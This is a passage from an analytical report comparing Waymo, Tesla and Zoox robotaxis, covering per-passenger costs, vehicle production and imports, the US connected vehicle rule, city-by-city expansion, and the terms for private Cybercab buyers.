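| Two | $0.99 | $0.71 |
| Three | $0.66 | $0.95, in two cars |
| Four | $0.49 | $0.71, in two cars |

If all parties travel equally far, an Ojai carrying Waymo's 2025 mix of party sizes would average 1.38 people per trip and cost $1.43 per passenger mile. Cybercabs carrying only the parties of one or two would average 1.17 people and cost $1.22 per passenger mile. The Cybercab's cost advantage shrinks from 55 cents to about 21 cents because the Ojai also carries the larger groups.

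Robotaxi companies generally charge by the trip, not by the passenger, so their profit depends on the cost per paid mile. The cost per passenger mile matters more to people who split a fare and to a city comparing robotaxis with buses. Carrying four people in an Ojai costs Waymo about 49 cents per person per mile, and carrying one costs four times that. The extra seats pay for themselves only if they bring in bookings that a two-seater would lose, or if passengers accept a higher fare for a larger vehicle.

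## Factories, supply and expansion from city to city

A low cost per mile helps a company only if it can get enough vehicles and has somewhere to run them. Fleet figures in the press often mix up vehicles built or imported, vehicles that carry passengers, and trips that passengers pay for, even though these numbers differ greatly. In August 2026, Waymo had imported more than ten Zeekr vans for every Ojai in its commercial fleet.

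### Waymo's imported vans

Zeekr ships the Ojai's base vehicle from China to the Port of Los Angeles. More than 3,200 arrived between 2024 and August 2026, according to a Forbes count of shipping records relayed in Electrek's *You can now ride a Chinese EV in the US* (2026). More than 2,600 of those vans came in 2026, or about 350 a month. Waymo and Magna, a Canadian car-parts maker, fit Waymo's self-driving system at a factory in Mesa. In February 2026 Waymo said the factory was beginning to scale towards a target capacity of tens of thousands of vehicles a year.

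Only about 300 of the imported vans were in commercial service that summer, according to ChinaTechNews' *Waymo Rolls Out Next-Gen Robotaxi in Major U.S. Cities* (2026). Electrek reported that nearly 1,000 more were at the Arizona factory, hundreds of them converted and ready to leave. The rest were presumably in testing, in transit or waiting elsewhere. The fleet has since grown. By 17 November, Waymo had registered 447 Ojais in Texas alone, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026), although a registered vehicle isn't necessarily carrying passengers.

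Jaguars still made up most of Waymo's fleet. The company had about 3,700 of them in August, which with 300 Ojais makes about 4,000 vehicles. Semafor reported the same fleet size in October, along with a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Semafor attributed these targets to people familiar with the plans.

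The 8,000 target may be achievable, because many of the vans are already in the country. The Jaguars, the 3,200 Zeekrs and another four and a half months of imports at 350 a month add up to about 8,500 vehicles. But Waymo would have had to put nearly 400 a week into service from late October, and some of the early imports are probably test vans. The 20,000 target is much harder because it requires 16,000 more vehicles in 14 months. That is over 1,100 a month, more than three times the rate of Waymo's van imports in 2026.

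### Tesla's assembly method

Tesla builds the whole Cybercab in Texas, using a method it calls "unboxed". In an ordinary car factory, workers and robots weld a complete body shell, paint it and send it down a line, where workers reach in through the door openings to install the seats, wiring and dashboard. With the unboxed method, Tesla builds the front, rear, floor and sides as separate modules at the same time. It attaches the seats to the floor module while that is still open on all sides, and joins the modules only at the end.

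More people and robots can work on an open module than inside a finished shell, so the line can be shorter and faster. When Tesla presented the idea in 2023, it forecast a factory 40% smaller and production costs up to 50% lower. But large, nearly finished modules have to fit together precisely, and a fault in one may not show until final assembly.

Musk warned in January 2026 that early production would be "agonizingly slow" because almost everything about the Cybercab was new. Production was still at the pilot stage in the first quarter, according to Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026). Three months later, Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) listed an installed capacity of more than 125,000 Cybercabs a year, with a warning that capacity doesn't equal the current production rate. The figure hadn't changed in the third quarter, according to 苏's *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (2026).

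Tesla doesn't report Cybercab output separately. Tesla (2026) announced that it built 7,004 vehicles other than the Model 3 and Model Y in the third quarter of 2026. Even if all of them had been Cybercabs, the Cybercab line would have run at 22% of its capacity. Some must have been Cybertrucks, so the actual rate was lower.

Texas registrations give a rough minimum for the number of Cybercabs built. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that the count stood at 573 from late October, rose by 200 on 17 November, and reached 1,107 after another 285 cars were added on 26 November. Tesla adds cars to the register itself, in batches, so the jumps don't show how fast the factory is building them. NHTSA had already estimated about 1,000 Cybercabs in early September, when far fewer were registered. A production line running every day at its installed capacity would build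 1,107 cars in a little over three days.

Musk's long-term goal for the line is one car every ten seconds, or about three million cars a year if it ran continuously. The installed capacity of 125,000 cars a year is about one car every four minutes, so Tesla would need to run the line about 25 times faster or build more lines to reach that output.

Tesla called battery packs the main near-term limit on its vehicle production, but the Cybercab's battery is small enough that cell supply shouldn't hold it back yet. Building 125,000 cars a year at 47.6 kWh each would use about 6 GWh of cells, against more than 40 GWh of annual capacity in Texas. A million Cybercabs a year would need nearly 48 GWh, about as much as the whole Texas cell plant can make, and the Semi lorry and some Model Ys use the same cells.

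Tesla is making room for higher production volumes. It plans to end Cybertruck production in Texas by late summer 2027 and spend €3 billion on its Berlin site, where a new plant could build up to a million Cybercabs a year from 2029, IT之家 reported. The Berlin plan is a target three years away, and the Cybercab had public riders in one city when Tesla announced it.

### Zoox's factory

Zoox opened a factory of about 220,000 square feet in Hayward, California, in June 2025. Zoox says the factory could eventually build 10,000 vehicles a year, but output has been far lower. Zoox's July 2026 recall covered 105 vehicles. If Hayward had built all of them, it would have averaged about eight a month, or 1% of its eventual capacity.

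Zoox had a reason not to hurry, because building hundreds of its older vehicles before switching to a new version would have left it with two sets of spare parts and an ageing fleet. It showed the new version in June 2026. Moon (2026), in *Amazon Zoox's latest robotaxi looks (marginally) less like a toy car*, describes it as meant for large-scale production, and Carscoops' *Zoox Unveils Its Production-Intent Robotaxi, Arrives Later This Year* (2026) said it would arrive later that year.

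### Vehicles and trips

| | Waymo Ojai | Tesla Cybercab | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built or imported | More than 3,200 (August 2026) | About 1,000 (September 2026, NHTSA's estimate) | At least 105 (July 2026) |
| Registered in Texas | 447 (17 November 2026) | 1,107 (26 November 2026) | No figure |
| Carrying passengers | About 300 (August 2026) | 45 (early September 2026) | Not published |
| Trips | Not published separately | Not published | 60,404 free trips in California (January to June 2026) |

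The number of Cybercabs in service has certainly risen since early September, when press reports put it at 45. Hale reports that riders had logged 518 different Cybercabs by late November. Hale writes for a small technology site, but the registrations continue the series in IT之家's report, and the sightings are plausible. The sightings may include test cars, and they leave out cars that no enthusiast has seen.

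Waymo, which publishes trip totals for its whole fleet, was giving about 500,000 paid rides a week in August 2026 and aiming for one million, according to Electrek. California's regulator provides a more precise count for part of the fleet, which gave a record 1,528,823 rides in September, or about 357,000 a week (Hubbard).

In the second quarter, Waymo's cars in California drove about 6.7 miles per ride, including empty miles. If the ratio was similar elsewhere, the 50.7 million driverless miles Waymo drove nationally that quarter would correspond to about 2.5 million rides a month, or 580,000 a week. Waymo's mileage therefore doesn't support the much higher figure in the headline of Herger's (2026) blog post, *4 Million Trips Per Month*.

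Tesla publishes Robotaxi mileage instead of trip counts, and Model Ys account for nearly all of it. By the end of September 2026, the service had driven almost two million miles with no supervisor in the car. That is eight or more times the previous quarter's increase, depending on how one reads 苏's summary.

The claim more likely means that the running total grew about eightfold in three months, since 苏 also mentions double-digit weekly growth. The Cybercab joined the service only on 3 September, so it can't have contributed much to the paid part of that total.

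### The connected vehicle rule

The main legal threat to Waymo's supply of vans is the connected vehicle rule, which the Commerce Department published in January 2025. The rule is meant to stop China and Russia from using a car's radio links or driving software to collect data or take control of the car. It covers connectivity systems, which handle radio signals above 450 MHz, such as mobile data, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. It also covers the software of automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving.

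| What the rule bans | From |
|---|---|
| Importing or selling vehicles with connectivity or self-driving software linked to China or Russia | Model year 2027 |
| Sales of connected vehicles by makers under Chinese or Russian ownership or control, even if they build the vehicles in America | Model year 2027 |
| Importing connectivity hardware linked to China or Russia | Model year 2030, or January 2029 for parts without a model year |

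The rule does not cover ordinary driver assistance, so Electrek's description of it as a ban on connectivity and driver-assistance hardware and software from 2027 is too broad. The description also merges the rule's separate dates. Batteries, motors and bodies, which are most of what Waymo buys from Zeekr, are not covered either.

Waymo's arrangement appears to comply with the wording of the rule. Electrek reports that the vans arrive without Chinese connectivity hardware or sensors, and Waymo installs its own American-designed system in Arizona. This satisfies the bans on software and hardware, as long as the van's other electronics contain nothing the bans cover.

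The ban on Chinese-owned makers is harder for Waymo to comply with, because Geely owns Zeekr. Waymo's best argument is that Zeekr doesn't sell a complete connected vehicle. The rule treats installing a self-driving system as a manufacturing step, so the van is complete only when it leaves Mesa, and an American company completes it. This reading is reasonable, but it depends on Zeekr delivering a van with no working connection. Companies declare their own compliance to Commerce, much as carmakers certify their own vehicles to NHTSA.

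Waymo's 2021 agreement with Geely helps only indirectly, because the rule takes effect by model year and doesn't exempt older contracts. But the agreement already had Geely supplying the vehicle and Waymo adding the self-driving system in the United States, so Waymo didn't have to redesign its supply chain when the rule came out.

Vans from before the 2027 model year are exempt from the software and ownership bans. That may be one reason Waymo imported more than four times as many vans in the first part of 2026 as in the previous two years, though its expansion plans would also explain the increase.

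Some members of Congress object to the Chinese-made vehicle as well as its software. At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing in February 2026, Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio attacked Waymo for relying on a Chinese carmaker while America competes with China in self-driving technology. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, answered that the company installs the driving system itself in the United States. That addresses the security concern, but every Ojai still brings business to a Chinese factory. If Congress banned whole vehicles from Chinese makers, removing the modem would no longer help.

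The Hyundai Ioniq 5 protects Waymo against that risk. Hyundai is South Korean, so the ban on Chinese-owned makers doesn't affect it. Waymo says it can rearrange its sixth-generation sensors to suit different vehicles, including the Ojai and the Ioniq 5. In August 2026, Waymo was still bringing the Ioniq 5 into use. Losing the Ojai would delay Waymo and leave it with a worse cabin, but it would still have a modern vehicle.

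The rule applies to Tesla and Zoox too. Both are American companies that assemble their vehicles in the United States, so they only have to keep Chinese and Russian suppliers out of the connectivity and self-driving systems.

### Opening a new city

In each new city, people first drive Waymo's cars around to make a detailed three-dimensional map of the lanes, kerbs and signals. The cars then drive themselves, at first with a specialist behind the wheel and later without one. Employees ride first, followed by selected members of the public and then everyone. Waymo announced its plans for Tampa in November 2025 and opened there a little over nine months later, on 1 September 2026. Herger reported that it opened in San Diego and Denver on the same day, bringing its total to 13 metropolitan areas.

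A new vehicle goes through similar steps even in a familiar city. The Ojai first carried employees, then gave the public free rides, and then paid ones. The van was due to go next to Denver, Las Vegas and San Diego.

*Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that by 20 October Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas and preparing about a dozen more. Waymo also had plans for ten other countries, including Canada, Japan and Germany.

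Hubbard found that after California's approval in August, the area in Waymo's filings grew from five counties to 18 and from 1,796 census tracts to 6,298. Waymo said it would expand gradually, and the public filings don't show the number of trips in each tract, so outsiders can't tell how much of the permitted area has rides.

Zoox follows much the same order but spends longer on free rides. In Las Vegas, it carried the public free for 11 months before charging. It began trips to the city's airport in September 2026, its first airport service (Williams, 2026, *Zoox launches first airport robotaxi service in major milestone*). In Santa Monica, employees were the first passengers in November, with a public waiting list to follow (Hall).

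Zoox's San Francisco service was concentrated downtown until December 2026, when the company added eight neighbourhoods and longer hours. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Amazon-Owned Zoox Expands Robotaxi Service Across San Francisco* that the additions include the Sunset, the Richmond and Bayview, so the service now covers much of the city. Rides are free, so the larger area mainly gives Zoox experience on more kinds of street before it gets the permits to charge.

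Tesla charged for rides from the day its service opened in Austin in June 2025, at first a flat $4.20 each, but kept a safety monitor in every car. It began removing the monitors in January 2026. The Cybercab began engineering drives on public roads in the second quarter, employee rides on the Texas factory's grounds in July, and public rides in September. Tesla lists testing, permits and training for local emergency crews among its preparations for new cities.

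### Tesla's claim about local preparation

Tesla argues that it can expand faster because its software works out the lanes and kerbs as the car drives, so it doesn't need detailed local maps. In principle, a system that can drive in Austin should need little extra work to drive in Orlando.

The best evidence for the claim is Tesla's launch of rides without safety monitors in Miami, Orlando and Tampa in a single month, July 2026. Tesla then operated in seven metropolitan areas, about a year after opening the first, though it still used human drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo took years to reach seven, but it opened three cities on one day in September, so detailed maps no longer seem to slow it down much.

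Counting cities also overstates the size of Tesla's service, because a city counts as live even if only a handful of cars serve a small part of it. Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo averaged 3.90 million driverless miles a week in the second quarter, while Tesla's best week up to mid-October came to 558,000. Waymo drove more miles a week in each of Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles than Tesla did across its whole network.

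Tesla does best in Austin. In the week ending 18 October its cars drove 438,000 miles there without a monitor, compared with a weekly average of about 406,000 for Waymo in the spring. Musk said it "was never a real contest". Lambert points out that this compares Tesla's best week with a Waymo average that is several months old. Matching Waymo's spring mileage in a large city nine months after removing the first monitors is still a real achievement. It shows that Tesla can add cars quickly in its home city, but not that other cities need little preparation.

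The Cybercab's own service area is much smaller than the claim suggests. Sinkewicz reported in October that Musk had announced a coming launch in Dallas (*Elon Musk says Tesla vehicle demand exceeding production*, 2026). A video in mid-November showed more than 50 Cybercabs parked there, but IT之家 noted that, as of 19 November, Austin was still the only city where the public could ride in one.

Even in Austin, the Cybercabs stayed off the highways. In September 2026, a trip that should have taken ten minutes took 70 because the car had to use ordinary streets. Tesla probably avoids highways because a mistake at 70 mph does far more harm than one at 25, and nobody in a car without controls can correct it. A lack of maps can't explain the restriction, since Tesla's customers use its supervised software on highways every day, and highway lanes are simpler than city streets. Waymo also stopped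 using freeways for more than two months in 2026, despite its extensive maps.

On the second-quarter call, Tesla's management named reliability as the key to expansion, according to the summary in Statementdog's *特斯拉 (TSLA) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Tesla probably saves some mapping work, but it still has to show that its cars are safe on each city's roads. Neither company publishes how long each stage takes, so the size of the saving is unknown.

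### Who owns the cars

Waymo and Zoox own and control their fleets, but Waymo shares some of the work with partners. In Austin and Atlanta, passengers have booked its cars through Uber since 2025, and Uber arranges the cleaning, repairs and depots. Lyft has a similar role in Nashville. Such partners bring customers and local staff, which makes it easier to start service in a new city, but they also take part of the fare.

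Tesla does everything itself and told investors in July that it didn't plan to work with other platforms in the near term. Its head of engineering, Moravy, said in October that all the Cybercabs coming off the Texas line were going to Tesla's fleet, and that customer sales would "start small". Musk added that Tesla would own most Cybercabs. *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel* (Dow, 2026) notes that this is hard to reconcile with Tesla's appeal for companies to buy fleets of them.

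Tesla opened Cybercab sales to individuals in November 2026, by invitation only, according to TechSpot's *Tesla is selling the Cybercab to private buyers* (2026). Buyers pay a non-refundable $1,000 deposit. Tesla planned the first deliveries for December in Austin but did not guarantee the date.

The Cybercab works only inside Tesla's Robotaxi service areas. Potter lists Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida. Tesla can change the boundaries, and the areas may cover only part of each city. If a new boundary left out an owner's home, the car couldn't drive itself there, and nobody could drive it by hand.

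Owners also may not use the car for ride-hailing, deliveries or rental, or add it to Tesla's Robotaxi network, unless Tesla gives written permission or releases a feature that allows it, according to TMTPost's *特斯拉Cybercab个人购车设使用限制，且暂禁商业用途* (2026). The restriction is notable because Musk spent years promising Tesla owners that their cars would earn money as robotaxis, and the Cybercab is the first Tesla built for that purpose. Muller (2026) writes in *Tesla's Cybercab* that owners get little control over how they use the car.

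Dow's word "useless" is too strong, however. Someone who can't drive, and who lives and works inside a service area, gets an always-available private car that drives itself to the door. The price isn't absurd either. Potter's ten-year total of $65,600 comes to about $547 a month, which would buy roughly 126 miles of Robotaxi rides at Tesla's spring 2026 fare of $4.35 a mile. Before insurance, electricity and parking, a person who travels more than 30 miles a week could save money by buying. Those costs could easily double the break-even distance.

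### What limits growth

Waymo had more cars than its passengers needed in the summer of 2026, at least in California. Its rides there fell by 3% in the third quarter while its mileage rose by 18%, and miles with no ride assigned rose by half (Hubbard). Hundreds of finished Ojais also stood ready in Arizona. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown ahead of demand, that cars may have been preparing for new territory, or that the pause on freeways may have left them badly spread out. Under any of these explanations, Waymo needed to open more places and attract more riders before it needed more vans.

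That would change if Waymo tried to reach 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. Money shouldn't be the obstacle, because 16,000 more Ojais at about $111,000 each would cost $1.8 billion, and Stumpf reports that Waymo has raised $5 billion in debt. Staffing might be a problem. Waymo's remote workers helped its Californian cars 4.9 times per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters, so five times the driving would require five times the help unless the software improves. The supply of base vehicles would probably run short first, because imports would have to triple and an act of Congress could stop them.

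Tesla's expansion is limited most by how well the Cybercab drives itself. The company has registered more than a thousand Cybercabs and its factory has room to build many more, but it keeps them off highways and had opened the service to the public in only one city by mid-November. Until Tesla trusts the software on more roads, any extra cars would sit unused. NHTSA's audit could become a tighter limit at any time, because an adverse finding would affect every Cybercab at once.

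Zoox is short of vehicles. It had about a hundred across Las Vegas, San Francisco and its test cities in July 2026, and each new neighbourhood spreads them more thinly, which means longer waits and more empty miles. Its exemption would let it deploy more than 20 times as many within a year, so that limit won't matter until the factory builds far more vehicles. If its Hayward factory ever approaches 10,000 vehicles a year, Zoox could deploy only a quarter of what it builds.
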